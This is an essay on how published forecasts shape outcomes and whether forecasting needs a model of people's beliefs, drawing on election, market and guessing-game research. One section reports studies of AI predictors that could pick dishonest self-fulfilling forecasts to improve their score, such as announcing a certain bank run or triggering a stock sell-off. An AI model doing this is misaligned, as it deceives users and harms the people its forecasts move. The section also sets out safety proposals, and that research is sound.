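It is hard to get enough trials under similar conditions to learn how publishing a forecast changes the outcome. A bank may assess thousands of loan applicants, but national elections are rare. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that there have been too few presidential elections to judge how accurate the forecasts are. Measuring the effect of publication from so few elections would be even harder. Repeated polls give a forecaster more data, but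 they measure what people say they will do. Conditions may also change between polls, since voters may trust the tenth forecast less than the first.

Some understanding of people could therefore help when a forecast is published for the first time or only once. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits," who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers," who copy them. Drivers avoiding traffic jams are hermits, and depositors joining a bank run are trackers. In his model, if a substantial share of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private one is possible. A forecaster who knows which type predominates has only a very crude model of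 people's beliefs, but knows what kind of reaction to expect.

In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concern for fairness. If they are right, a forecaster might expect a trailing candidate to gain more sympathy votes if voters think the media has treated that candidate unfairly. Even then, this reasoning might not beat a simple guess from earlier elections. When reactions are weak, ignoring them adds little error. In the bandwagon example, the private figure was off by only half a point when published, which is less than the error in most polls.

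### What forecasts do to voters

The survey experiment *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found that people were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls. It also found some evidence that falling support put voters off, but no evidence of an underdog effect. The effects had the same direction for large and small parties.

Forecasts can also affect whether people vote at all. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) studied this by showing 4,151 Americans either a candidate's projected vote share in an imaginary Senate race or her chance of winning it. People told that she would get 55 percent of the vote expected her to get 56.5 percent on average. Those shown the same projection as an 87 percent chance of winning expected her to get 64.6 percent. Some had apparently confused her chance of winning with her vote share. In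 both groups, about 93 percent said they would vote, but saying so in a survey takes less effort than voting.

Their second experiment therefore charged people $1 to vote. The researchers put 1,171 participants into teams for five rounds of a game. Voting supposedly raised the team's chance of winning, and each participant gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, participants saw randomly assigned figures for their team's vote share and chance of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the stated chance of winning was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points from even. Vote share had no detectable effect, but it ranged only from 40 to 60 percent and the estimate was imprecise.

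The game also shows how an overly simple model of beliefs can mislead. Players who cared only about money should have voted only if they had more than a one in four chance of casting the deciding vote, which would rule out voting in all but the closest races. But participants kept voting in lopsided races, apparently going by a rough sense of whether their vote might matter. A forecaster using the measured decline in voting would have done better than one who assumed players maximized their winnings.

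Westwood and colleagues suggested that such effects could have mattered in 2016, when forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 percent chance of winning. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7. But the experiment found no sign that the effect differed between the leading and trailing teams, and if both sides stay home equally, the winner doesn't change. Forecasts could explain Clinton's defeat only if they reached or persuaded more of her supporters than Trump's, and Westwood and colleagues did find that forecasting sites had left-leaning audiences. In their *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper*, they acknowledged that their work couldn't definitively show whether forecasts had played a decisive role.

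Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. But exit polls leave much less doubt about the result than a forecast does. In American field experiments, telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those reached, while postcards had no detectable effect.

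Forecasts may also move markets. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly forecast a 60 percent chance that Republicans would win the House. Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50 percent, and US government bond yields rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Westwood and colleagues take this as evidence that traders followed the forecast. But traders could see the same early counts, so some may have made the same mistake independently. The forecast could only have affected bets on the result, because the polls had closed in much of the country.

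### AI predictors with several self-fulfilling answers

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that only answer questions and have no goals of their own. Forecasts that affect their own outcomes complicate this plan, because a question can have more than one answer that would come true if published.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues gave an example close to Merton's in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and depositors react so that the true probability becomes

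f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent, the resulting probability matches the forecast. If it starts with any other forecast and keeps republishing the resulting probability, the forecast moves toward 10 percent if it started below 60, and toward 90 percent if it started above 60. The table shows the expected Brier score for these three forecasts and for the two extremes.

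| Published chance of a bank run | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI using this formula to maximize its score would announce that a bank run was certain. That forecast would be slightly dishonest and would seriously harm the bank. To choose it, the AI would need only a model of how the number of withdrawals depended on the number it published, without any representation of depositors' fear of losing their savings.

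Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for any scoring rule that normally rewards honesty, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after it is published. This can happen even when exactly one fixed point exists. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. This is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes. Repeatedly retraining a model or using a prediction market leads to forecasts at or near a fixed point but doesn't ensure that the fixed point is a good one.

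In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worry that a powerful predictor might choose answers that make the world easier to predict. If investors trade on its forecasts, it could predict a fall in the stock market and cause the sell-off that makes the prediction true. Even if all the investors would prefer prices to rise, each is better off selling if the others are going to. A model trained on historical data has never influenced the events it predicts, so training neither rewards nor penalizes exploiting that influence. The danger therefore depends on how the model generalizes from its training.

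One proposed remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this is enough, because other AI systems might predict the answer and act on it. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) makes the simpler objection that the person asking will read the answer, so the forecast describes a situation that won't occur.

Another approach changes what the system is rewarded for. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If each earns only what it gains over its rival, neither benefits from making the world more predictable for both. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its published answers never influence what it learns. Separate software would decide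 which answers to release, following explicit rules that people can audit. The researchers argue that such a predictor could forecast how people would react to its answers without choosing answers for their effects.

The outer software must still choose when several answers would come true. Heitzig proposes removing that choice by having the system report a set of probabilities according to a rule fixed in advance. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true. One version of his rule reports a range from 10 to 90 percent, which is honest but not very useful to the founder. The other starts from her chance of success if the AI gives no answer, 40 percent, and follows how people would react from there. It reports mostly values between 10 and 26 percent and omits 80 and 90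 percent, although either forecast would have come true if announced.

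## Elections: past results, polls, and asking voters who will win

Elections are a good test of whether leaving beliefs out makes forecasts less accurate, because forecasters with different methods predict the same vote and the count shows who came closest. In the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, halfway through Donald Trump's second term, voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 senators. Trump's Republicans lost control of both chambers. Democrats gained nine Senate seats, for a majority of 56 to 44. Two days after the vote, Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, put the Democrats at 255 to 260 House seats.

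Some forecasters based their predictions on the economy and past election results. Others asked people how they would vote or which party they expected to win, and one group used a language model to simulate voters.

### The economy and past results

The economist Ray Fair has been forecasting presidential elections with an equation since 1980. PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation* gives a recent version, which simplifies to

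V = 48.06 + I × (0.21 + 0.673G − 0.721P + 0.792Z) + 2.25 DPER − 3.76 DUR + 3.25 WAR

V is the Democratic percentage of the two-party vote. G is the growth rate of output per person in the first three quarters of the election year. P is the inflation rate over the 15 quarters before the election, and Z is the number of those quarters in which output per person grew faster than 3.2 percent a year. I is 1 if a Democrat holds the White House and −1 if a Republican does, so a strong economy helps whichever party is in power. DPER is 1 if a Democratic president is running again, −1 if a Republican president is, and 0 otherwise. DUR lowers the predicted vote for a party that has held the White House for two terms or more, and WAR applies only to elections around the world wars.

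In 2024 the Democrats had held the White House for one term and the sitting president was not on the ballot, so the equation shrinks to

V = 48.27 + 0.673G − 0.721P + 0.792Z

Fair's equation doesn't include anyone's opinion. In November 2022, two years before the election, Fair first forecast a Democratic share of 48.2 percent, using predicted values for the economy. The final forecast was 49.5 percent, and the Democrats got 49.3. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the equation's standard error is about 3 points. With errors that large, a forecast of 49.5 percent implies that the Democrats had about a 43 percent chance of winning the popular vote, which is close to a coin flip. Fair's similar equation for the House was off by 1.3 points.

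The equation comes from a theory about what voters think. Fair (2026) describes the theory in *Explaining and Predicting the Two-Party Mid-Term House Vote Share*. In it, voters judge how the parties have handled the economy and choose the one they expect to leave them better off. Tests on elections going back to 1916 suggested that voters look only at the record of the party in power and ignore how its opponents did when they last held power. Fair used ideas about voters' beliefs to choose the variables, but the forecast itself is reduced-form.

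The political scientist Alan Abramowitz uses an even simpler model for midterms, which he describes in *Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House*. Its two inputs are the number of seats the president's party has to defend and that party's lead or deficit on the *generic ballot*, a poll question about which party's candidate people would vote for in their House district. He fitted the model to the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, and it explains more than 80 percent of the variation in House seat changes and a little over two-thirds in the Senate.

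In the spring of 2025, the model implied that the Republicans would lose about 13 House seats and 5 Senate seats even if the parties were tied in the polls. Each point of Democratic lead would cost them another 2.6 House seats and 0.36 Senate seats. The final polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, so the model's prediction would have been:

- House: 13 + 9 × 2.6 = about 36 seats lost
- Senate: 5 + 9 × 0.36 = about 8 seats lost

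The Republicans actually lost 40 to 45 House seats and 9 Senate seats. The forecast was impressively close for a model that contains nothing about candidates, issues or district boundaries. But nearly two-thirds of the predicted House loss comes from polls, in which people report their own intentions, and only the rest comes from seat numbers and history.

Abramowitz had distrusted the Senate figure because only one of the Republican seats was in a state that Kamala Harris had carried in 2024. He thought Democrats would probably need a lead of close to 10 points to take four or more seats from the Republicans.

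Tien and Lewis-Beck (2026), in *Political Economy Forecasts*, based their basic model on presidential approval, income growth and how long the president's party has been in office, without using voting-intention polls. After adjusting for local conditions and the quality of candidates, they expected the Republicans to lose 17 to 33 House seats and 6 or 7 Senate seats. They correctly forecast which party would control each chamber, but the Republicans lost more seats in both than the top of the forecast range. Approval ratings also come from surveys, so even this model relies partly on what people think.

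A simple base rate predicted control of the House almost as well as any other forecast. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, notes that Democrats had won the House in nine of the ten midterms under a Republican president since 1954, all but 2002. The table compares that rate with final probabilities collected by Morris, who runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne.

| Forecast | Democrats win House | Brier score | Democrats win Senate | Brier score |
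|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, nine in ten | 90% | 0.010 | – | – |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0004 | 79% | 0.044 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.002 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket (a betting market) | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.058 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | – | – |

The base rate beat two professional forecasters, Decision Desk HQ and VoteHub (which gave the Democrats 89 percent), and the others could improve on it by at most 0.01. But the base rate was slightly inflated. Fisher points out that until the 1990s Democrats won the House whoever was president. In midterms since then under Republican presidents, they have won it two times out of three.

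The Senate was harder to forecast. *The Economist* gave each party an even chance of winning control, which scores 0.25. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott, 2026), an overview of 17 academic studies, reported that all 12 House forecasts favored the Democrats, but that most forecasters expected the Republicans to narrowly keep the Senate.

### Asking people how they will vote

A forecaster who uses an intention poll draws on voters' beliefs without having to model them. Respondents have already weighed the economy, the candidates and the president, and they report their choice without the reasons behind it.

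Early polls can be quite informative when combined with other data. The Economist's model adds special elections and presidential approval to the generic ballot. The Economist reports that in midterms since 1942, the model missed the popular vote by an average of 1.4 points of vote share 190 days before the election and 0.9 points by election day. If those figures hold up, the forecast became only half a point more accurate over the last six months of the campaign.

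Polls were less accurate than usual in 2026. Morris (2026) found that the final generic-ballot polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, while the count had them on track to win by about 14. Across that measure and individual races, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. They outperformed their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. Stevenson (2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*) found that polling averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race.

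Pollsters differed widely in accuracy. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final polls of five firms in six close Senate races. The New York Times/Siena polls missed the margin by 2.1 points on average, and Emerson's missed it by 7.15. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Emerson polled only four of the six races. Every miss of more than 5 points was in the same direction.

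Morris blames most of the error on turnout models. Pollsters must guess which respondents will vote, and many rely partly on records of who voted in the past. The models that used voting history most heavily seem to have had the largest errors. Respondents to Morris's polls who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result. They also recalled voting for Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, similar to the margin of about 5 points in a large survey of people who voted in 2026.

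This supports the claim that ignoring people's state of mind can make forecasts less accurate. Past voting is a good guide to turnout as long as both parties' supporters are about as keen to vote as they used to be. In 2026 they weren't, and asking people about their plans predicted turnout better than using their voting records.

This evidence comes from only one election, though, and some of the polls Morris evaluated were Morris's own. The check on recalled votes also can't rule out that Trump voters who had switched sides were less willing to answer surveys. People's statements about whether they will vote are often unreliable, which is why pollsters started using voting history.

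No one needed a detailed account of voters' beliefs to see the change coming, either. Political Wire's *A First Look at How the Polls Did* (2026) quotes the Pew Research Center as saying that polls had consistently found Democratic supporters more interested, more engaged and more likely to vote. A pollster could have added a measure of enthusiasm to the turnout model without knowing why Democrats were enthusiastic.

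### Asking people who will win

A poll can also ask people who they think will win. This has often predicted elections better than asking how they plan to vote, even though few voters know much about forecasting.

In *Forecasting Elections: Voter Intentions versus Expectations*, the economists David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers compared asking people who they intend to vote for with asking who they expect to win. They looked at presidential races state by state, using the American National Election Studies, academic surveys that began asking both questions in the 1950s. When the two questions pointed to different winners, the expectation question was right about three times in four. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated that people answered the expectation question as if each had polled about twenty friends.

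Andreas Graefe reached a similar result in *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections* (2014). In 89 percent of 217 American surveys from 1932 to 2012, most respondents correctly predicted the winner. Graefe also converted the answers into vote-share forecasts for the seven presidential elections from 1988 to 2012. Their average error was 51 percent lower than that of polls of voting intentions published on the same day, but only 6 percent lower than that of prediction markets.

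The improvement could come from what respondents know about how other people will vote. Suppose 52 percent of voters support a candidate, and each person surveyed knows how 21 randomly chosen voters will vote and expects the candidate with more support in that group to win. About 57 percent of respondents will then name the leading candidate, because about 57 percent of such groups will contain a majority for her. A forecaster can work backward from that figure to estimate her actual support at 52 percent.

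Asking voters who will win also gives a more precise estimate. With 1,000 respondents, an intention poll has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with about 0.4 points for the expectation question when its answers are converted back to vote share in this way. An intention poll would need more than 13,000 respondents to match that.

Friends tend to agree with each other, and two respondents may know the same people, so the real gain is smaller than it would be if friends were chosen at random. But asking voters who will win can still correct some of the faults of an ordinary sample. If a poll reaches too few Republicans, for example, the Democrats it reaches may have Republican relatives. Rothschild and Wolfers found that expectation questions could give accurate forecasts even from very unrepresentative samples.

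In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018), Mirta Galesic and colleagues asked people how their social contacts would vote, a more concrete question than who would win. The answers improved predictions of the 2016 American and 2017 French presidential elections compared with asking people about their own votes. They also helped explain why some individuals changed their minds at the last minute. An advantage of the question is that respondents only have to report on people they know, so their answers depend less on what they have read about the race.

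In both versions, the forecaster needs no belief model because the respondents supply what they know about other people. Some respondents may be using theory of mind, for instance to work out that a disappointed brother-in-law won't vote, while others may just have seen a campaign sign in a neighbor's garden. These surveys therefore can't show that understanding people contributes nothing to the forecast.

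Asking voters who will win did poorly well before the 2026 midterms. In April 2025, Leiter, Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier surveyed Americans about whether the Republicans would lose their majorities in Congress. The answers suggested that the party would keep at least one chamber. According to the Denver Gazette, Republicans were very confident about keeping Congress and Democrats were gloomy. Trump had won five months earlier, and people probably expected the mood of that election to last until the next one. They couldn't report how their friends would vote because most of their friends wouldn't have decided yet.

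Later answers were better. *Citizen forecasts and the 2026 US congressional midterm elections* (2026), by the same three political scientists, used four surveys from September 2025 to May 2026, which gave the Democrats a strong chance of winning the House and left the Senate open. The forecast was right about the House, as was every other method. By then respondents could also have been repeating what they had heard about the polls. The Pew Research Center found that Americans, like professional forecasters, gave the Democrats better odds in the House than in the Senate. Asking voters who will win is much less useful if their answers come from the forecasts that the survey is supposed to improve.

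### Asking a language model to play the voters

The newest method comes closest to a belief model, at least in form. Researchers describe an imaginary voter to a language model, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for thousands of voters. They call the result a *silicon sample*.

*Out of One, Many* (2023), an influential early study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, gave the language model GPT-3 short descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Studies. GPT-3's predictions closely matched the votes these people had reported in 2012, 2016 and 2020. But the descriptions included each person's party and ideology. Anyone told that a voter is a strong Republican can guess the vote without considering the voter's beliefs, so the match is weak evidence that GPT-3 did more than make a reduced-form forecast.

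James Bisbee and colleagues were more critical in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). ChatGPT's average answers were close to those of real people, but its answers varied too little from one imaginary person to another. Small changes in wording changed the results, and so did asking the same question again three months later. A forecaster using such a sample would have trouble telling whether a change in the answers came from a shift in public opinion or an update to the software.

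Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, tried to make the imaginary voters more realistic for the 2026 House elections. They drew on research into how people answer survey questions, which treats an answer as the product of several mental steps, such as recalling relevant facts and forming a judgment. Their procedure went roughly as follows:

1. Write a biography for each imaginary voter.
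2. Add memories of important events.
3. Randomly assign some of the voters to form a judgment from news stories, and have the others answer from memory alone.
4. Take each voter through the stages of deciding whether to vote and for whom.
5. Estimate from the answers how different kinds of people would vote, and weight these estimates by how many such people live in each district and in the country.

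The researchers compared this with a simpler version that gave the language model only demographic facts. The added detail moved the forecast toward the Democrats, the direction the real polls suggested, but it produced a Democratic lead of 18.7 points when the polling average at the time was 8.7. Jonaitis and colleagues describe this as a leftward bias and say their results don't conclusively establish how well the method predicts. They also can't say how much each added detail contributed. The imaginary voters who read the news leaned further toward the Democrats than those who didn't, but the difference was very uncertain.

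The Democrats then won by about 14 points. The simulated voters had overestimated that margin by 4.7 points and the polling average had underestimated it by 5.3, so the simulation was slightly closer. This is probably a coincidence. A language model that leans left in every election will look accurate when the polls underestimate the left, but it would have done badly in 2020, when the polls overestimated the Democrats. We would need forecasts published before several elections to distinguish predictive skill from a fixed bias.

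The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the forecasts depend on voters' beliefs. The biography and memories describe an imaginary voter's experiences, but the language model might still choose a party mainly from the voter's age, race and education. If adding memories improved the forecasts, that would suggest the model used them, but it wouldn't show how.

Pew lists fake respondents and synthetic AI surveys among the things that made the 2026 midterms hard to poll. If language models answer surveys meant for people, polls of voting intention could pick up the same biases as silicon samples without anyone noticing.

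### New parties, withdrawn candidates and tactical votes

Methods based on past results work least well when voters face a new choice. In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King publish a forecast for Congress that uses no district or state polls, and they warn that it misses scandals and surprisingly strong challengers. They also offer two versions that add polls.

A new party is an extreme case because it has no past results for a model to use. Fair's equation also divides the vote between two parties, so it cannot forecast a third party's share. Emmanuel Macron founded his party in 2016 and won the French presidency the next year. Forecasters could still ask people about their votes, and the social-circle question did well in that election. They needed current information about voters, which they could get without a theory of why Macron appealed to them.

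*Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* reports that the political science journal that publishes many of these forecasts let its authors update their models after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. In Fair's equation, the withdrawal changes DPER from 1 to 0 and lowers the predicted Democratic share by 2.25 points. The equation treats losing any sitting president as a disadvantage because incumbents have usually done better than newcomers. But many Democrats wanted Biden to withdraw because they believed voters thought he was too old, and they expected Harris to do better.

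Fair's final forecast was 0.2 points from Harris's share, so leaving out voters' opinion of Biden did not visibly reduce its accuracy. A forecaster in November needed only to predict the result for the candidate who was running, but someone advising the party in July 2024 needed to compare Harris with Biden. For that comparison, the equation left out the main argument for replacing Biden, and nobody knows what share he would have received.

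Tactical voting makes beliefs matter more directly. Suppose party A has 40 percent support in a British constituency, B has 33 and C has 27, and C's supporters would all rather see B win than A. If a third of them switch to B, B wins 42 to 40. Whether they switch depends on whether they think B is the stronger challenger. If they think C is, they will vote for C and A will win, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

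Voters can often tell from the last result in their constituency which challenger is stronger, so a model based on past results may predict switching to that challenger reasonably well. The model is more likely to fail when the parties' old ranking no longer holds, such as after a new party rises or boundaries change. A poll taken just before the vote can pick up the switching if people have already decided. Months earlier, a forecaster has to judge which challenger voters will come to see as stronger, and each voter's view depends on what the others seem likely to do.

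## Markets: guessing what other traders will guess

Someone who buys shares to sell next month faces the tactical voter's problem, because next month's price depends on what other people will pay. In *The General Theory* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice of all the entrants. An entrant who wanted to win had to ignore her own taste and work out which faces the others would pick. But the others would be doing the same, so she had to guess what they expected the average choice to be.

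If forecasting requires a belief model anywhere, it ought to be here.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

Economists study Keynes's contest with a simpler game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The best guess depends on how many steps ahead the other players think.

| Level of reasoning | What the player expects of the others | Guess |
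|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; picks at random | 50 on average |
| 1 | They are at level 0 | 50 × 2/3 = 33.3 |
| 2 | They are at level 1 | 33.3 × 2/3 = 22.2 |
| 3 | They are at level 2 | 22.2 × 2/3 = 14.8 |
| Unlimited | They also reason without limit | 0 |

Zero is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that if everyone chose it, nobody could gain by switching. But it is a good guess only if the other players also choose it.

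Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 students play in groups of 15 to 18. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, so the winning number was about 24.5. Many guesses were near 33 or 22, as the first two levels predict, and nobody chose zero. The best guess was close to level 2, and about a quarter of the students guessed near it. A student who reasoned all the way to zero would have lost to one who stopped after two steps, so the useful skill was judging where others would stop. In a later experiment by Gill and coauthors, people with better judgment reasoned at higher levels but chose zero less often.

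In 1997 three publications invited their readers to play for prizes such as $800 or a pair of airline tickets. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) compared the results in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*.

| Contest | Entries | Average | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, Britain | 1,476 | 18.9 | 13 |
| Expansión, Spain | 3,696 | 25.5 | 16.99 |
| Spektrum der Wissenschaft, Germany | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 |

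Guesses again clustered at 33 and 22, but this time also at the equilibrium. Some German readers sent in comments explaining why unlimited reasoning leads to zero. In a random sample of 50 of these readers, 21 chose 0 or 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers, usually because they doubted everyone else would reason that far. They were right, but most of them still guessed too low, since the average of all 50 guesses was only 6.

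### Predicting the winner from past games

A forecaster could ignore all this reasoning and predict from past winning numbers. Averaging any two of the newspaper results predicts the third to within about three points. That is a good forecast, though it probably wouldn't win a contest with thousands of entrants.

Some readers ran trial contests before entering. Like a pollster who asks voters who will win, they relied on other people's reasoning and counted the answers. One German entrant ran a trial on the internet with 150 people. The winning number in the trial was 14.81, so he submitted 14.2 to the magazine, where the winning entry was 14.7. Of the 21 entrants who reported running trials, half chose numbers between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of all entrants.

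The table also works when the same group plays repeatedly. Nagel's students played four rounds and saw the results after each one. In one group the average fell from 37.7 to 20.2, then to 10.0 and 3.2. A forecaster who predicts each winning number by multiplying the previous round's average by 4/9 misses by less than two points on average across the four groups, and never by more than 3.3. Multiplying by 4/9 corresponds to two steps of reasoning (2/3 × 2/3), but a forecaster could get about the same figure by fitting a line to one group's results, without any theory of what the players were thinking.

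The players may not have been thinking much about one another by then. Nagel found little sign that they reasoned more deeply from round to round. About 73 percent of the changes in their guesses went in the direction predicted by a simpler rule. Under this rule, a player who had guessed too high relative to the previous round's average cut her next guess by a larger proportion, and one who had guessed too low cut it by a smaller one.

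A table of past winners can fail in several ways, most obviously when different people play. A forecaster relying on the newspaper results would have expected about 15 from Nagel's students, almost ten points too low. Nagel and colleagues found that 20 to 40 percent of game theorists chose zero, compared with 13 percent of newspaper readers. A belief model doesn't solve this problem by itself. Level 2 fits the students and level 3 fits the newspaper readers, but the theory gives no way to tell in advance which level to expect from each group.

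Modeling how players reason is more useful when the rules change. Nagel ran another version with 48 students in which the target was half the average. A forecaster who had seen only the two-thirds games could scale the old winning number down proportionally, from 24.5 to 18.4. A forecaster who assumed that level 2 reasoning would still win would predict 50 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12.5. The actual winning number was about 13.5. The same method was less accurate when the target was four thirds of the average, where it gives 88.9 and the winning number was about 80.

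Players can also change the outcome on purpose. One entrant in the Spanish contest emailed friends asking them to enter 100 and to pass the request on, presumably so that the entrant could win with a higher number. The email had little effect, but a hundred more such entries would have raised the winning number from 17.0 to 18.3. A forecaster could have learned of this plan from a copy of the email but not from earlier results.

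### Traders who bid at random

In the guessing game, a number is worth choosing only because of what others choose, but in most markets buyers also have some use for what they buy. In 1993, the economists Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder showed how well such a market can work when the traders have no beliefs about each other.

In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) describes coming across the result while teaching a course on computerized trading. The students, mostly taking business degrees, traded in a *double auction*, where buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. Each of the six buyers knew what a unit was worth to her, and each of the six sellers knew what it cost him, but none knew anyone else's figures. Supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

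The students then wrote programs to trade for them and challenged their teachers to enter one too. Gode and Sunder's program was a single line of code. A seller asked for a random amount between his cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and what the unit was worth to her. The program had no memory and was not designed to maximize profit. Twelve copies of it captured about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, almost exactly what the students had managed. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and didn't find one.

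Much of the explanation is that people who value something more can bid more for it. Suppose a seller offers one item that costs her nothing. One buyer values it at $100, and a large crowd of others value it at $60. Each person bids a random amount up to their own value. The crowd's highest bid will be very close to $60, so the first buyer has a 40 percent chance of outbidding them. The other 60 percent of the time, the item goes to someone who values it at $40 less. The expected loss is 0.6 × $40 = $24, so even this crude auction captures 76 percent of the possible $100 gain.

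If the crowd valued the item at $90, it would usually outbid the first buyer, but each mistake would waste only $10. The expected loss is largest, at $25, when the crowd values the item at $50. Random bidding in this auction therefore captures at least 75 percent of the possible gains on average. According to Sunder, letting sellers name prices as well raises that minimum to 81 percent, and most markets exceed it.

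A forecaster who knows what buyers want and what sellers' costs are can use this to predict how well such a market will work without representing anyone's beliefs. *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) applied a similar idea to the London Stock Exchange. In its model, traders place orders at random, at rates taken from the data. Across 11 stocks, the model explained 96 percent of the variation in the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76 percent of the variation in how quickly prices moved around. It did not predict whether a price would rise or fall, which is what most people want from a market forecast.

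Gode and Sunder concluded that market rules produce most of the efficiency usually credited to traders' intelligence. Critics accept that the random traders were efficient but dispute the reason. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object to calling the traders' limits a budget. A market can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying $100 for something worth $60 to her, because that value is private. The random traders never did this because they were programmed to avoid losses, which requires at least some rationality. When Gode and Sunder removed that restriction, the market worked much worse.

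Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the prices converged. In a typical trading period, the random traders' prices had a standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that even the average price could be far from the equilibrium when supply and demand were not symmetrical. Another replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, traced the original results to an overlooked detail of the trading rules.

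The random traders are therefore a poor guide to prices. Gjerstad and Shachat compare them with simulated traders who form beliefs, and these produce a standard deviation of 1.74, nearly the same as human traders do. These beliefs are only about how likely an offer is to be accepted, which the traders estimate from how often others accepted similar offers earlier. In this market, the simulated traders came close to the human result without considering what anyone else knows or wants.

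Thinking may still be profitable in a market that works well with traders who don't think. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman trained a program by trial and error to trade against random bidders, and it found strategies more profitable than the bidders' own. Forecasting how a market will behave is therefore a different problem from making money in it.

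### Does reading minds make a better trader?

In financial markets, unlike in the double auctions above, some traders know more than others about what a share is worth, and many buy only to resell. Both differences give a trader reason to guess what others are thinking, and a few experiments have measured whether traders who are better at this earn more.

Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010), in *Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"*, studied markets with insiders, traders with private information about an asset's value. They first scanned the brains of about 20 people watching such markets, and saw more activity in areas associated with theory of mind than when there were no insiders. They then asked a few dozen people to predict the next price change. Those who predicted well also tended to score well on two tests of theory of mind, but skill at mathematics did not predict success.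 In one test, people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of their eyes. In the other, they watch a film of moving shapes that seem to chase and help each other.

This is some of the most direct evidence that understanding people helps with forecasting, because the task was purely prediction. But with so few participants, only a correlation of about 0.3 or more would be statistically significant, and small studies with significant results tend to overstate the effect. The correlation also doesn't prove that participants were working out what the insiders knew. People who are good at noticing small changes in a face may also be good at noticing small changes in prices.

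*What Makes a Good Trader?* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter, 2018) examined traders' profits in experiments where an asset was worth 50, 240 or 490 and each trader learned one value that it did *not* have. Suppose half the traders know it isn't worth 50 and the other half know it isn't worth 240. Together they could work out that it is worth 490, but no one could from their own information alone. A trader who has ruled out 50 and sees the price climb past 240 should suspect that someone else has ruled out 240, though the buyers pushing the price up could also be guessing.

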